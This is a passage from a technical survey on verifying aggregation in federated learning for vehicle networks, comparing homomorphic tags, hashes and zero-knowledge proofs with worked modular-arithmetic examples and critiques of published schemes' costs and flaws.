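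The check works only if the aggregator doesn't know the key. The error (11, −7) has the tag 77 − 77 = 0, so an aggregator that knows the key can return (20, 5) instead of (9, 12) without being detected. A single vehicle could give it the key, but an aggregator that sees updates together with their tags can also compute the key itself. From A and B it gets 3k₁ + 5k₂ = 76 and 4k₁ + k₂ = 39, and the only solution modulo 101 is (7, 11). Tag schemes therefore have to hide the updates, the tags or both from the aggregator. They also need a new key in each round, because with a fixed key the aggregator could return last round's total with last round's tag.

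The arithmetic works on whole numbers, so vehicles have to round their updates. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, measured how this rounding affects accuracy. With four decimal places, accuracy matched ordinary training on all three image datasets they tried. With two decimal places, accuracy on one dataset fell from 79% to 10%.

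Tags work as easily for weighted averages as for plain ones. Each vehicle multiplies its update by its number of training examples, appends that number as one more parameter, and then computes the tag. The tag therefore covers the total count, so an RSU can't turn 400 examples into 4,000, although a vehicle can still overstate its own count. This check doesn't work for medians or trimmed means because they aren't linear, so the median of several tags is not the tag of the median. If the aggregator screens the updates and averages those it keeps, tags can confirm the average but not that the aggregator selected the updates correctly.

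### Which updates went into the total

An aggregator that drops C's update can drop C's tag too. It then returns (7, 6) with the tag 76 + 39 = 115, which is 14 modulo 101, and the check passes. It can also count A twice. The total becomes (12, 17), and the tags add up to 69 modulo 101, which is the correct tag for (12, 17). A simple linear tag shows only that the total is some weighted combination of the vehicles' updates, with weights the aggregator can choose. The vehicles also have to agree on who took part.

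One remedy is to add a secret offset to each vehicle's tag. Eltaras, Sabry and colleagues (2023) did this in *Efficient Verifiable Protocol for Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, where organisations such as hospitals or banks run auxiliary nodes that help generate the keys. Suppose the offsets for A, B and C are 10, 20 and 30. The tags become 86, 59 and 9, and their sum leaves a remainder of 53. The vehicles know only that the offsets add up to 60, so they expect 94 + 60 = 154, which also leaves 53. If the aggregator drops C or counts A twice, the check now fails because the offsets in the sum no longer add up to 60.

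However, Zarinjouei (2023), in *On the Completeness of Verifiable Secure Aggregation in the Presence of Dropouts*, found that the protocol also rejects honest results. The protocol fixes the total of the offsets during the key exchange, before anyone knows which participants will upload an update. If C drives out of range between the key exchange and the upload, an honest aggregator returns (7, 6) with the tag 86 + 59 = 145, which leaves 44. The other vehicles expect 14 + 60 = 74 and reject the result. Zarinjouei proves that such a dropout, which the protocol was supposed to tolerate, causes an honest result to be rejected with overwhelming probability.

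In Zarinjouei's repair, the auxiliary nodes add up the offsets only after the aggregator has announced who uploaded. The vehicles now expect 14 + 30 = 44 and accept. The repair adds only a few more encrypted messages. But the aggregator supplies the list of uploads, so it can still exclude C by leaving C off the list.

No change to the tag formula can solve this completely. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious omission looks the same as a lost connection, so a protocol that tolerates lost connections can guarantee only a correct total for a stated list of participants. If C is still in range, it can notice that it is missing from the list and complain, but it can't prove that its update arrived in time. A signed receipt would prove it, but an aggregator that intends to drop C can withhold the receipt. Requiring a minimum number of participants limits the damage.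 If the protocol stops whenever fewer than eight of ten vehicles remain, the aggregator can leave out at most two.

### Hashes that anyone can compute

A linearly homomorphic hash works like a tag but needs no secret key. It uses public numbers g₁ to g_d:

H(x) = g₁^x₁ · g₂^x₂ · … · g_d^x_d

Multiplying the hashes of several updates gives the hash of their sum. To see the connection with tags, suppose that g₁ = g⁷ and g₂ = g¹¹, in a number system where exponents count modulo 101. The hash of A's update is then g⁷⁶, and the product of all three hashes is g⁹⁴, the hash of (9, 12). The key (7, 11) is now in the exponents. Recovering it from the public numbers means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible in a large enough system. These exponents must be unknown to everyone, including whoever set up the scheme. Hashing takes one exponentiation per parameter, which is much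 slower than the one multiplication per parameter that a tag needs.

*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) counts VerifyNet and VeriFL, both from about 2020, as the early schemes that brought these hashes to federated learning. VerifyNet was the first scheme for verifiable aggregation, according to Zhou, but it sent a lot of extra data and verification was slow. VeriFL reduced the extra data to an amount that doesn't depend on the size of the model. *PriVeriFL* (Wang, Polato and colleagues, 2024) criticizes both schemes for needing four exchanges between participant and aggregator in every training round.

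VeriFL's participants committed to their hashes before receiving the total and opened the commitments afterward. This stopped a dishonest participant from choosing a hash to fit a false total. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022), by one of VeriFL's designers, showed that the opened hashes could reveal the updates and presented a repair. The same update always produces the same hash, so an aggregator that suspects C sent either (2, 6) or (2, 7) can hash both and see which matches. Guessing is impractical when an update could take a vast number of values, but some updates are predictable. For example, a parked car with no new data might send an update that rounds to zero everywhere.

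The repaired protocol hashes the updates only after masking them:

1. Each vehicle draws a random seed for a personal mask, commits to it, and gives the other vehicles encrypted pieces of it as a backup. It also agrees on a shared mask with every other vehicle, which will cancel in the sum.
2. It adds all its masks to its update and sends the result to the aggregator, together with the hash of the masked update.
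3. The aggregator adds up the masked updates and sends out the masked total and the individual hashes.
4. Each vehicle signs the list of participants with their hashes and commitments. It continues only if enough others have signed exactly the same list.
5. The vehicles reveal their seeds and remove the personal masks from the total. To verify the result, each one compares the hash of the masked total with the product of the individual hashes.

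If A's masks add up to (50, 20), its update of (3, 5) becomes (53, 25) and its hash changes from g⁷⁶ to g⁴⁰. An aggregator that guesses (3, 5) correctly can no longer confirm the guess. The shared masks stay secret, so A's update remains hidden even after A reveals its personal seed.

Hashing masked updates should also help an honest aggregator defend itself. Suppose that vehicles use secret-key tags and C sends 81 instead of 80. The tags no longer match the correctly computed total, and the vehicles will blame the aggregator. In the repaired VeriFL, the aggregator holds both the masked update and its hash. Anyone can compute the hash, so the aggregator could find the mismatch before adding C's update. This would take one extra exponentiation per parameter for each vehicle.

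### When a vehicle leaves halfway

If C leaves before sending its masked update, the remaining vehicles combine their backup pieces of the key used to generate C's shared masks and remove these masks from the total. If C leaves after sending its masked update, the total includes its personal mask, so the others reconstruct C's personal seed to remove that mask.

They must never reveal both, because the aggregator could then remove every mask from C's update. It could try to get both by telling some vehicles that C had uploaded and others that C had not. The signatures in step 4 prevent this, so agreement on who took part protects privacy as well as the sum.

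The number of vehicles that must sign depends on how many might collude. Let N be the number of vehicles, t the number of signatures required and c the number of vehicles working with the aggregator. The colluders can sign two different lists, but an honest vehicle signs only one. Completing both lists therefore takes 2(t − c) honest signatures, and there are only N − c honest vehicles. With N = 10, t = 8 and c = 5, the aggregator would need six honest signatures but there are only five honest vehicles. With c = 6, it would need four and there are four, so the protection fails. In general, Guo requires c to be less than both t and 2t − N. Lowering t to 7 lets the protocol tolerate the loss of three vehicles instead of two, but only three colluders instead of five.

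Recovering the missing values when participants drop out takes time. LightVeriFL, by Buyukates, So and colleagues (2024), speeds up this recovery while keeping the hashes and commitments at a constant length. The server reconstructs the combined hash of all the dropped participants in one step. In earlier schemes, the server recovered the hashes one by one, and the work could grow with the square of the number of participants. Bottoni and colleagues object that LightVeriFL needs more coordination because participants have to share their commitments with one another before sending them to the server.

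A passing vehicle may not stay near an RSU long enough for several exchanges, so FOVA needs only one message from each participant per round. *TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) also needs only one. *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets participants disconnect as soon as they have uploaded. Each participant adds two hidden linear tags to its update, along with a value that ties the update to its context, and then encrypts it. The aggregation sums the tags and these values along with the updates, and three servers check the result. This suits a passing car, but the car has to trust the servers because it doesn't check the total itself.

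### Checking several rounds at once

Hashing a long total takes the most computation in the check, so both LightVeriFL and the repaired VeriFL let a vehicle verify several rounds with one hash. *SoK* (2024), a survey of verifiable federated learning between organisations, describes the method. The vehicle multiplies each round's total by its own random coefficient, adds the results, and hashes the sum. It then compares this hash with the same combination of the participants' hashes. For ten rounds with 20,000 parameters each, it computes about 20,000 exponentiations for the totals instead of 200,000.

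The coefficients have to be random because errors could otherwise cancel. Suppose the aggregator adds (1, 0) to the total in one round and subtracts it in the next. The plain sum of the two totals is correct, so a check without coefficients passes. With coefficients of 3 and 8, an error of (−5, 0) remains and the check fails. Such a pair of errors cancels only if the two coefficients are equal, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening in arithmetic modulo 101.

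The saving comes from delaying the check. With batches of ten, a false total in the first round may go unnoticed until the tenth, and by then the vehicles have trained on it nine times. A vehicle that takes part in only one round at each RSU saves nothing.

### Authenticators with a separate key for each vehicle

Bottoni and colleagues avoid a shared secret in a different way. Each participant has its own secret key and publishes a matching verification key. It uses the secret key to compute an authenticator for its update, a kind of signature that the aggregator can combine with others. The combined authenticator is valid only for the sum of the updates, and only under the verification keys of the participants who contributed. The aggregator can't authenticate an invented update because it has no registered key for it. As in VeriFL, masks hide the updates.

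For a million parameters, divided into ten blocks, a participant sends about 2.8 kilobytes of authenticators. On a server with 32 virtual processors, computing them took 2.8 seconds and checking the combined result took 10 milliseconds. The difference is surprising, since both steps have to process all million parameters, and the paper does not explain it. Combining the authenticators of 1,000 participants took 15 milliseconds. A trusted party must set up the scheme but can then go offline. The scheme does not yet handle participants who drop out, which the paper suggests as future work.

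Public verification keys appear to let the aggregator test guesses about a single vehicle's update, as it could with VeriFL's original hashes. The aggregator receives each vehicle's authenticator separately, and the checking procedure accepts any set of participants, apparently including a set of one. Palazzo, Dekker and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Public Verifiability Against Internal Adversaries*, designed their signature scheme to prevent this. They multiply each participant's signature by a random factor, and the factors cancel only when every signature is present. This stops anyone from checking an individual signature, but it also means that participants can't drop out partway through in the basic version.

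### Two servers that check each other

Zhou returns to simple secret-key tags and uses two servers to hide them. Each vehicle splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original. It sends one part to the computation server. The verification server can generate the other from a key it shares with the vehicle, so the vehicle doesn't have to send it. The vehicle splits its tag the same way, with the servers' roles reversed. The servers add up their parts and exchange masked results. Each vehicle then downloads the masked total from the computation server and its masked tag from the verification server, and removes the masks with keys that only the vehicles can combine. Neither server sees the total or its tag, and each supplies half of the verification key.

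Zhou tested the scheme with 1,000 users, 5% of whom dropped out. For an update of 20,000 parameters, each user spent about 18 milliseconds per round. Computing the tag took 8.2 milliseconds and checking the total took 9.5, so verification seems to account for nearly all of the 18 milliseconds. Both times rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The tests ran in Python on a server processor, not on a vehicle's computer. OPSA, a scheme that uses exponentiations and a protected processor, needs about 33 milliseconds for each of the two steps, but Zhou took these figures from the OPSA paper, so they come from a different machine.

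The servers agree on who took part by exchanging lists of the vehicles they have heard from and keeping the names that appear on both. One exchange of messages per round is enough, and any number of vehicles can drop out. However, either server can exclude a vehicle by claiming that its message never arrived. In the basic version, vehicles also take the number of participants from the computation server alone, and the tag doesn't cover it. A false number would rescale every parameter in the average. The version for weighted averages prevents this because the weights are part of the tagged update.

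Arithmetic modulo R creates another risk. In the earlier example, 110 and 9 are the same number modulo 101. Guo warns that an attacker can send crafted updates that make the total wrap around like this, and that the hash check doesn't prevent it. Zhou expects the tag check to fail if the total overflows, but in Zhou's tests the updates and the tags use the same R, so both wrap around together and the check would pass. Zhou's threat model excludes this attack because it assumes that users follow the protocol.

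The main objection to the design is that it requires two servers that do not collude, which *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* calls a strong assumption. Zhou answers that different cloud providers, or servers in different countries, have contracts and conflicting interests that keep them from colluding. In a vehicle network, a city's RSUs and a carmaker's server could fill the two roles, but they would have to exchange a message as large as the model in each round.

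### Flaws found after publication

Several of these schemes proved insecure after publication. Hahn, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *VerSA*, attacked the verification step of earlier work and recovered 98% of the encrypted local models within 21 hours. Their protocol, VERSA, replaces computationally heavy cryptography with linear tags and a pseudorandom generator, a fast function that stretches a short key into a long random-looking sequence. Luo, Wang and Yan then published a comment on VERSA, and Zhou lists the protocol as having known issues. Palazzo and colleagues note that two of VerifyNet, VeriFL and VERSA have needed security fixes.

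*VOSA* combined encrypted updates with a check that each user could run, and handled dropouts by changing the group of participants. Wu and Zhang published an analysis of VOSA's security in 2024, and Zhou describes that security as broken. *Vulnerabilities of NSPFL*, by Wu, Luo and colleagues, identifies faults in that scheme's privacy protection and integrity checks. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* re-examines VerifyNet on the assumption that the server may collude with participants or replay old messages.

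The tags of the parts add up to the tag of the whole by simple algebra. None of these results casts doubt on that, and the flaws are in the protocols built around it. VeriFL published values that revealed too much, and the protocol of Eltaras and colleagues counted the wrong participants. Short tags are easy to compute but hard to deploy safely, and researchers have had less time to look for attacks on schemes from the past year or two than on VERSA or VOSA.

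### Tags on the road

Tags suit the layered networks of RSUs and cloud servers because the cloud can add the RSUs' sums and tags to get the overall total and its tag. Suppose A and B send their updates to one RSU and C sends its update to another. The first RSU reports (7, 6) with the tag 14, the second reports (2, 6) with the tag 80, and the cloud's total of (9, 12) has the tag 94. The vehicles can check this total without trusting either layer. If the cloud also holds the key, it can check each RSU's sum and identify which one cheated, but it can also forge totals.

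*A Verifiable Federated Learning Scheme Based on Homomorphic Encryption and Group Signature* adapts homomorphic hashes to vehicle networks. Vehicles encrypt their updates so that the encrypted values can be added, and they can disconnect after uploading. A linearly homomorphic hash then confirms the sum. Vehicles also sign their messages with group signatures, which show that a member of the group sent a message but not which one. If a result looks wrong, an authority can trace the sender. This tracing would be useful against a vehicle that sends a false hash to discredit an honest roadside unit (RSU).

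This scheme reduces communication by 71% and 67% compared with two earlier vehicle schemes, and the vehicles' computation by 14% and 54%. The aggregator spends most of its time checking the group signatures. The paper's operation counts and timings imply about 36 milliseconds of work for ten vehicles and about 350 for a hundred. These counts include only one encryption per vehicle, whatever the size of the model, so they probably describe updates that fit in a single encrypted message.

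Other vehicle schemes use "verifiable" in a different sense. *A Verifiable Federated Learning Scheme for Highly Dynamic Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* (Li Yahong, Li Yijing and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that tracks changes in the set of participants. Every 20 milliseconds, vehicles report their position and speed, and the RSU removes those that have left its range, adds new arrivals and broadcasts the updated list. Only vehicles on the list train and upload. The RSU combines their signatures into one, which a regional authority can check in a single step. As in Xu and Liu's scheme, the authority can also trace a malicious vehicle's pseudonym and expel the vehicle, here with the RSU's help.

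After checking the combined signature, the authority decrypts the sum and computes the average itself. The vehicles receive no tag or hash that would let them detect a false average.

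## The case for requiring a cryptographic proof of the computation

Tags can confirm only linear calculations, such as sums, so they can't confirm a median or show that a vehicle trained its model. A zero-knowledge proof can cover any program that runs for a known number of steps, including one that adds updates, screens them, tests a model or trains one. It shows that someone ran the program correctly and reveals nothing else about the inputs.

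Whoever checks the proof doesn't have to trust the prover, rely on special hardware or take part in the round. A carmaker, a regulator and a passing car can all check the same proof, and an honest RSU can use it to answer a false complaint. With some proof systems, checking also takes very little compute. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* tested Groth16, a widely used system, and found that proofs were 128 bytes regardless of model size and that the server could check them in milliseconds.

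### From a computation to a list of equations

Like tags, proof systems do their arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime. The designer writes the computation as a list of constraints, each of which states that one value times another equals a third. Suppose vehicle A wants to prove that its update has a squared length of 34 without revealing that the update is (3, 5). The constraints are:

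x₁ × x₁ = u

x₂ × x₂ = v

(u + v) × 1 = 34

Vehicle A fills in x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5, u = 9 and v = 25, and keeps these values secret. Additions take almost no extra work because they fit inside a constraint, as u + v does here. Every multiplication of two secret values needs its own constraint, so running a neural network on a few images can take many millions of constraints.

With Groth16, the work then has four steps:

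1. **Setup.** Someone processes the constraints once to produce a proving key and a verification key. The keys depend on the structure of the model but not on its parameters, so every vehicle can use them in every round.
2. **Commitment.** The prover publishes a commitment to its secret inputs, such as its update.
3. **Proof.** The prover runs the computation, records every intermediate value and condenses them into a proof with the proving key.
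4. **Check.** Anyone with the verification key can check the proof against the commitment and the claimed result.

A short proof can cover millions of constraints because the system combines them into one equation between polynomials and tests it at a single random point. If even one constraint fails, the two sides are different polynomials, which agree at almost no points. Groth16 hides the random point inside the keys, so anyone who ran the setup and kept the point could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) assigns the setup to the organisation that starts the training, and everyone has to trust it to run the setup honestly. Other systems, such as Bulletproofs, derive their random values by hashing public data, so they need no secret setup, but their proofs are longer.

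Who proves and who checks depends on the job. An RSU that combines updates proves its result to the vehicles, and a vehicle proves facts to the RSU about its own update. If a vehicle hires an RSU to train for it, the RSU proves its work to the vehicle.

### Why decimals, comparisons and sorting are costly

Model parameters are decimals, and a proof needs many constraints to express how ordinary computer arithmetic shifts and rounds them at every step. Proof systems therefore multiply each number by a power of two, such as 2²⁴, and round it to a whole number. The product of two such numbers is too large by a factor of 2²⁴, so the prover has to divide it by that factor and round again before the next layer of the network.

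Rounded division is neither a sum nor a product, so Fu and colleagues have the prover supply both the quotient and the remainder. To show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 after rounding down, the prover supplies 3 and 2, and a constraint checks that 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. A second check must confirm that the remainder is between 0 and 4, or the prover could claim a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7.

That second check is a comparison, which takes more work to prove than a multiplication. Modulo 101, −1 and 100 are the same number, so modular arithmetic has no built-in way to determine which of two numbers is larger. To show that a value lies between 0 and 7, the prover splits it into three bits, then shows that each bit satisfies b × b = b, which only 0 and 1 do, and that b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ equals the value. Comparing two 32-bit numbers this way takes about 33 constraints, while a multiplication takes one.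 Fu and colleagues avoid some of this work by rearranging their formulas so that intermediate values never become negative.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a zero-knowledge prover can't stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, as an ordinary program can, because the stopping point would reveal something about the data. The constraints therefore have to cover the worst case every time.

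Sorting adds especially many constraints to the proof because each comparison takes about 33. For the coordinate-wise median of ten vehicles' updates with a million parameters each, just comparing every value with the claimed median takes ten million comparisons, or about 330 million constraints. A rule that gives each vehicle one similarity score needs a few tens of millions of multiplications but only ten comparisons.

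### Proving that the sum is right

In zkFL, by Wang and colleagues, the aggregator proves that its total matches the participants' signed commitments. The participants could check this themselves by multiplying the commitments together, but each would have to download all of them, which a short proof can avoid. Fu and colleagues object that the aggregator in such systems still receives the participants' models and can extract private information from them, even if it adds them up correctly.

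Al Zami, Uddin and Nguyen (2025) report in *Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning* that this kind of proof takes little time and adds little data. In their system, a drone collects updates from devices on the ground and combines them. With a model of about 230,000 parameters, the drone took 1.46 milliseconds on average to produce its proof, and each device checked it in 0.28 milliseconds. The proof and a signature added 7.8 kilobytes to the 916 kilobytes of parameters.

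These figures are for proving a very narrow statement. Each device sends g^w · h^s, which the paper calls encryption but which has the form of a Pedersen commitment. The drone multiplies these values and proves that its result is their product. In the published algorithm, however, the devices receive only the product and the proof. The individual factors are the drone's private input, and nothing in the proof ties them to the devices' signatures. A drone could therefore invent factors for any result it chose and still produce a valid proof. Including the signed commitments in the public statement would fix this.

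The timing is also hard to reconcile with 230,000 separate values, because it leaves about 6 nanoseconds per parameter, much less than a single elliptic-curve operation takes. A separate commitment for every parameter would add about 7.4 megabytes per device. The benchmark therefore probably covered only one or a few values per update. Even the 7.8 kilobytes are hard to explain, because a Groth16 proof and the 256-byte signature together take up less than 0.4 kilobytes.

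Al Zami and colleagues also report that the proofs stop poisoning. In their simulation, one device began training on wrong labels in round 20, and the final accuracy on handwritten digits was 92% with the scheme and about 80% without it. The algorithm's only proof can't explain this difference, because the drone makes it after combining the updates, and an update trained on wrong labels can still be combined correctly. The paper describes one plot of the system's response as "idealized behavior", so the simulation may have assumed that the system rejects bad updates.

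### Proving that an update obeys a bound

A vehicle can prove that its update is neither too large nor too small. *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) uses such a proof in a system where participants share models through a distributed ledger instead of a central server. In each round, a committee publishes lower and upper limits on the length of an update, and each participant uses a Bulletproof to show that its update is between them. The upper limit blocks huge updates that can wreck an average, and the lower limit stops participants from skipping training and resubmitting an old model with a tiny change.

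For 1.3 million parameters, the proof took 26 seconds on a 16-core server or 2.6 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and was 8.1 kilobytes long. Another proof shows that the new model's outputs on fixed test inputs differ enough from the old model's. It took 2.4 seconds on the server for every model tested.

Proving that an update's length is within set limits takes little computation, but random noise of the right length passes, and so would the small coordinated changes that defeated several robust rules in the tests by Ergisi and colleagues. The lower limit can also reject honest participants, since their updates shrink as the model approaches its final state.

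In the scheme proposed in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, the server trains a benchmark model on 400 clean examples and sends it to the participants. Each participant proves the cosine similarity between its own model and the benchmark, and sends only the proof and a hash of its model, about 160 bytes in all. The server then requests full models from the highest scorers. With 20 participants holding noisy images of digits, accepting only the top four models gave an accuracy above 90%, better than accepting all 20. Requesting fewer full models could save a lot of radio time at a busy junction.

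But the participants receive the benchmark before they report, so one of them could submit the benchmark itself and get a perfect score without training. The design assumes that a separate proof has already shown that participants trained honestly. Its timing tests also stopped at 4,096 parameters, so they provide little evidence about models of a realistic size.

### Proving how well a model performs

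In Taherpour and Wang's main proof, a participant commits to its model and to a private batch of test examples, then proves the model's loss, a measure of its error, on that batch. Other participants check the proofs and favor models with low losses. The table lists the resources needed for a batch of ten examples.

| Model | Parameters | Proving on a server | Proving on a GPU | Proving key | Checking | Proof size |
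| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fully connected network | 3,600 | 3.2 s | 0.51 s | 0.16 GB | 0.021 s | 21 kB |
| Recurrent network for text | 29,000 | 360 s | 44 s | 4.3 GB | 0.108 s | 41 kB |
| MobileNetV2, for images | 1.3 million | 665 s | 76 s | 31 GB | 0.095 s | 118 kB |

The image network does about 300 times as much arithmetic per example as the text network but takes less than twice as long to prove, which contradicts the paper's description of proving time as roughly proportional to arithmetic. Recurrent networks use curved functions that don't reduce neatly to sums and products, which may account for some of the discrepancy. The paper names Groth16 as its proof system, but its proofs are far larger than Groth16's 128 bytes, probably because the software it lists, EZKL and zkML, builds on a different system, Halo 2.

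To avoid delays, participants publish their updates immediately and send the proofs later, within a grace period of two rounds. Taherpour and Wang consider this long enough for the image network's proof, which takes 76 seconds on a GPU, but they put a round at 24 to 30 seconds, so two rounds last at most 60 seconds. A participant that trains in every round would fall further behind on its proofs each time. Without a GPU, one proof takes more than 20 rounds, and by then many later models have built on the unproved update.

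In simulations with 15 participants, the system's accuracy on handwritten digits was 99% when 5% of participants were malicious and 88% when 30% were. The accuracy of ChainFL, a competing ledger system, fell from 70% to 50% over the same range. The attackers added noise to their updates and manipulated the ledger. These results support selecting models by proven loss when the test data is chosen honestly, but they don't cover attackers who choose easy examples to test on.

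Fu and colleagues avoid private test data by having the organisation running the task send everyone the same test examples, which participants receive only after committing to their models. This prevents a participant from tuning its committed model to the test, but if the organisation reuses the examples, the participant may already know the answers in the next round. Fu and colleagues call the method "Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training", but it proves only a model's accuracy, so a participant could pass with a good model copied from someone else.

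On a laptop, generating a proof took 195 seconds for a neural network that classifies colour photographs and 168 seconds for one that classifies digits. Based on their layer sizes, the photograph network has about 75,000 parameters and the digit network about 102,000. The photograph network takes longer despite having fewer parameters because it applies the same parameters at many positions in the image, and each use needs its own multiplications. Checking took about 4.9 seconds with 100 participants, including the time to collect votes from two-thirds of them.

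The participant with the highest proven accuracy then combines everyone's models for that round. In the tests, a third of the participants were malicious and claimed false accuracies to get this job, and the proofs stopped them. But no proof covers the aggregation, so a participant who wins the job honestly can still publish a false average.

### Proving the training itself

Neither a bound on the update nor a good test score tells a vehicle whether an RSU that it hired did all the training.

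A proof of training covers every step of gradient descent. For each step, the constraints reproduce the predictions, error and gradient from the committed model, a batch of committed data and the agreed settings, then check that the next committed model follows from them. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the prover can't leave any out. The batches also have to follow an order that the prover can't choose, such as one derived from a public random number. Otherwise the prover could train repeatedly on a few convenient examples.

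*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* lists several systems that prove some or all of the local training. One of them, Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), proves the training of deep neural networks on data the prover has committed to.

Taherpour and Wang's measurements give a rough estimate of how long a general-purpose proof of training would take. Their participants train on five batches of 50 examples per round. Computing gradients roughly triples the arithmetic, so a proof of training would cover the equivalent of about 750 ordinary runs of the model, compared with ten in their proof of loss. If proving time grows in proportion, a proof would take about 4 minutes on the server for the 3,600-parameter network, and about 14 hours for the 1.3-million-parameter network, or 95 minutes on the GPU. A system designed for training should be faster, and participants could agree to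 produce a proof only when someone challenges a result. But proving every vehicle's training in every round looks unrealistic for models of this size.

### Proving the screening and the average together

One objection to statistical screening is that participants have to trust the node that runs it. Lesaignoux and colleagues address this with a protocol in which the aggregator screens the updates, averages those it accepts, and proves that it did both correctly. Proving the median or Krum would take too much computation, so the protocol uses a rule with few comparisons.

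Each participant first scales its update to a length of 1. It publishes a separate Pedersen commitment to every coordinate, plus one to the original length, on a bulletin board whose entries nobody can change or delete. It signs these commitments together with the round number, so nobody can reuse them later. It also sends the aggregator the values needed to open the commitments. The aggregator therefore sees every update, while the public sees none. (Other protocols also hide the updates from the aggregator.)

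The aggregator adds up the scaled updates and computes the cosine similarity between each update and the sum. Take the three vehicles from the tag example and a malicious fourth, D:

| Vehicle | Update | Scaled update | Cosine similarity to the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 5) | (0.51, 0.86) | 1.00 |
| B | (4, 1) | (0.97, 0.24) | 0.75 |
| C | (2, 6) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.96 |
| D | (−40, −30) | (−0.80, −0.60) | −0.95 |

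Scaling is essential here because the unscaled updates add up to (−31, −18), which points almost exactly in D's direction, so D would look like the most typical vehicle. After scaling, a threshold of 0.7 removes D, and the average of the other three is (3, 4). The paper's timing tests used a threshold of 0.903, which would also reject B, an honest vehicle that has simply seen different traffic, and change the average to (2.5, 5.5).

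Computing a cosine normally takes a square root and a division. To avoid both, the aggregator proves an equivalent statement about squares. If s is the sum and w_i is a scaled update, then w_i passes when

(s · w_i)² ≥ threshold² × ‖s‖² and s · w_i ≥ 0

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the minus sign. Without it, D would pass.

For each participant, the aggregator then commits to a secret bit, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. It proves that the bit correctly records whether the update passed, without revealing the bit. Participants can't find out whether their own updates were rejected, so an attacker can't use the result to learn how close to the threshold it can go. Publishing the decisions would simplify the proof but remove this protection.

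Finally, the aggregator multiplies each scaled update by its secret bit and its original length, adds up the results and divides by m, the number of updates accepted, which also stays secret. For each coordinate, it publishes a rounded average z and proves that m·z differs from the total S by at most m/2.

Each vehicle posts its own signed commitments to a public bulletin board, and the verifier builds the statement to be proved from all those posted before the deadline. If the aggregator leaves out a vehicle, the aggregator's proof no longer matches that statement. Tag schemes can't guarantee that such omissions are detected. However, the bulletin board has to be reliable, and a vehicle that posts its commitments but drives away before sending the values to open them seems likely to block the round. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume in their experiments that no vehicle drops out.

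The protocol is also vulnerable to long updates, because the cosine ignores an update's length but the final average restores it. If D sends (3,000, 5,000), its direction matches A's, so it passes easily and the average becomes about (752, 1,253). The protocol restricts every number to a public range, so a tight limit on length would stop this attack, but the paper's ranges are meant to prevent overflow. It would be sensible to add a length proof like the one in ZK-HybridFL.

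### Accuracy and cost of proved screening

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the screening rule on handwritten characters, artificial tabular data and tweet sentiment, using six attacks and making between 10% and 40% of participants malicious. On average, the final model was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than one trained by plain averaging without an attack. FLAegis, an earlier rule by some of the same researchers, lost 1.8 points, but its computation is impractical to prove cryptographically.

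The coordinate-wise median lost 2.8 points on average, so the two rules are practically equal, and the median did better on two of the three datasets. The new rule's advantage is therefore not accuracy but that an aggregator can prove it applied the rule with a reasonable amount of computation. The new rule's worst results were considerably worse than its average. With 40% of participants malicious, one attack reduced accuracy on the artificial data from 92% to about 80%.

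One of the detection results is hard to believe. In the Mimic attack, all the malicious participants copy one honest participant's update. The paper reports that, in the test on handwritten characters, the rule classified every participant correctly under this attack. But a rule that uses only the updates has to classify identical ones the same way, so it should have misclassified either the honest participant or the ones copying it.

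The researchers built a prototype in Python that produced and checked proofs within minutes, using hundreds of megabytes of storage. For larger systems, they estimated the times with a calculator that assumes a large cloud server:

| Parameters | Participants | Proving | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
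| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

These estimates call for some caution because they don't seem to match how the prototype scaled. The time for the two largest parts of its proof grew in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of participants, but in the first two rows of the table, ten times as many parameters add only 36% to the proving time.

The estimates also hold only if no participant colludes with the aggregator to submit a wrongly scaled update. To rule this out, each participant has to prove that it scaled its update correctly, which takes about 16 seconds for 100,000 parameters and 156 seconds for a million. With 1,000 participants and a million parameters, checking these proofs takes another 28 minutes, twice as long as checking the main proof.

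The commitments take up about 33 bytes each, so a million of them come to 33 megabytes per participant, compared with 4 megabytes for the update in ordinary 32-bit numbers. Checking a round with 100 participants requires downloading about 3.3 gigabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues have organisations such as hospitals in mind, which may take weeks to collect medical scans and can wait minutes or hours for a proof. A city could similarly use the protocol to audit its RSUs overnight, but a passing car could not check the result itself.

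### Correct computations on false data

A commitment fixes the data a participant used but can't show where the data came from. Taherpour and Wang acknowledge that a participant can pick test examples on which its model already does well, or invent easy ones, and then truthfully prove the resulting loss. Their additional proofs require the model to change by a minimum amount but don't restrict which examples the participant tests it on.

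Proofs of training have the same gap. A car could train on images of empty roads labelled as traffic jams and still produce a valid proof. The exception is when a device outsources training to an RSU. The device can compute the commitment from its own data before sending it, so a valid proof shows that the RSU trained on the data it received. The proof still gives the other vehicles in the round no evidence that the device's data was real.

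## The case for running the aggregator in attested hardware

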